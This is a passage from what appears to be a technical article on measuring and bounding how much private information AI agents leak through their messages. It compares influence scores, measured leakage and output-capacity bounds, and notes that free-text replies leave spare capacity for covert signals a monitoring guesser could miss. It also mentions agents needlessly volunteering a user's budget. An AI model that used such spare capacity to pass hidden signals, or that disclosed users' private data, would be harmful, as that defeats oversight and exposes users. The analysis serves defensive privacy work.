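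The score does not cap leakage, because it measures the effect of small changes to the prompt, and a different secret is usually a large change. Suppose the calendar assistant will almost certainly answer "busy" when the slot is taken. Small changes to the numbers barely affect that answer, so the score is close to zero. But an empty slot would have produced "free", so the answer reveals up to one bit. The score can also be too high, because the formula has no upper limit, whereas a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000 can carry at most 17.6 bits.

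Štorek and colleagues use the scores to rank passages, and a second model decides whether the most influential ones indicate a violation. They report that the ranking caught almost all of the relevant passages in three agent benchmarks. With a small model making the final decision, the system matched or exceeded GPT-5.5 alone on a standard measure of accuracy, at up to 81 times lower cost. The method can therefore help locate possible leaks, but it cannot show that there are none.

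### Comparing the figures for one task

A designer can compare measured leakage, required bits and the count bound as long as all three concern the same observer and it is clear which data each refers to. The table compares them for the routing task, using min-entropy leakage as the measured figure. It assumes that a free-text message has 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000 and that each destination has one standard form.

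| | Free text | Standard form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Required bits about the destination | 4 | 4 |
| Required bits about the private bit | 0 | 0 |
| Leakage of the private bit | 1 bit, measured | at most 0.028 bits |
| Count bound | 528 bits | 4 bits |

With free text, the recipient's chance of naming the private bit rises from 50% to 100%, so the measured leakage is 1 bit, none of which the task requires. When measured leakage is well above the required bits, the agent is revealing information the task doesn't need, and the designer should be able to stop that leak without making the agent less useful, as the standard form does here.

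The gap between the count bound and the required bits is spare capacity. Free text leaves 524 bits of it, enough to carry four 128-bit keys, and the standard form removes all of it. If the required bits alone exceed what the user can tolerate, no cap will help, and the designer has to change the task or refuse it.

A count bound far above the measured leakage is harder to interpret, because the agent may have many choices that it doesn't use to leak, or the tests may have missed a leak. Here the testers looked for one private bit, but the 528 bits allowed by the bound could also carry the rest of the record. Further tests can raise the measured leakage if they find a leak, but lowering the upper bound requires restricting the output or knowing more about how the system works.

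If guessers succeed more often than the count bound permits, and by more than chance can explain, the analyst has probably left something out of the output set, such as timing. The analyst can also test the guesser by asking it for something the message is meant to convey, such as the destination. If it can't name the destination from a message that the real recipient understands, its failure to find other secrets is little evidence that they didn't leak.

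### Leakage that the task does not need

Theory shows that some tasks force a trade-off between usefulness and leakage, yet the negotiation experiment reduced leakage and increased usefulness at the same time. These findings are compatible because the theoretical limits describe the best possible system, and the untrained agents were far from it. For example, an agent that volunteers its user's budget can become both more discreet and more useful by withholding it. On tasks that do force a trade-off, it appears only after this kind of needless leakage has been removed.

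How soon that happens depends on the task. Huang and colleagues designed negotiation tasks that never require the agent to disclose a private fact, so everything the other party recovers is needless leakage. Their results therefore can't show how agents would do when the answer itself depends on protected data. The supplier recommendation is such a case, and training can't remove the 3 bits it requires.

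The hint game is closer to that case. The ally and the model share no password, so the hint has to fit the secret better than the decoys do, and an outsider with the same associations will learn something from it. But the hint might not have to leak much. One that fit six of the twelve words equally well would score only 9%, and could still stand out from decoys that fit all twelve. The best human hints averaged 34%, so even they may have revealed more than necessary.

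Training to reduce needless leakage lowers the count bound only by making replies shorter. If the trained Qwen3-4B's average reply of 92 words is about 120 tokens long, it can still carry more than 2,000 bits. The training did not discourage signals that the guesser would miss.
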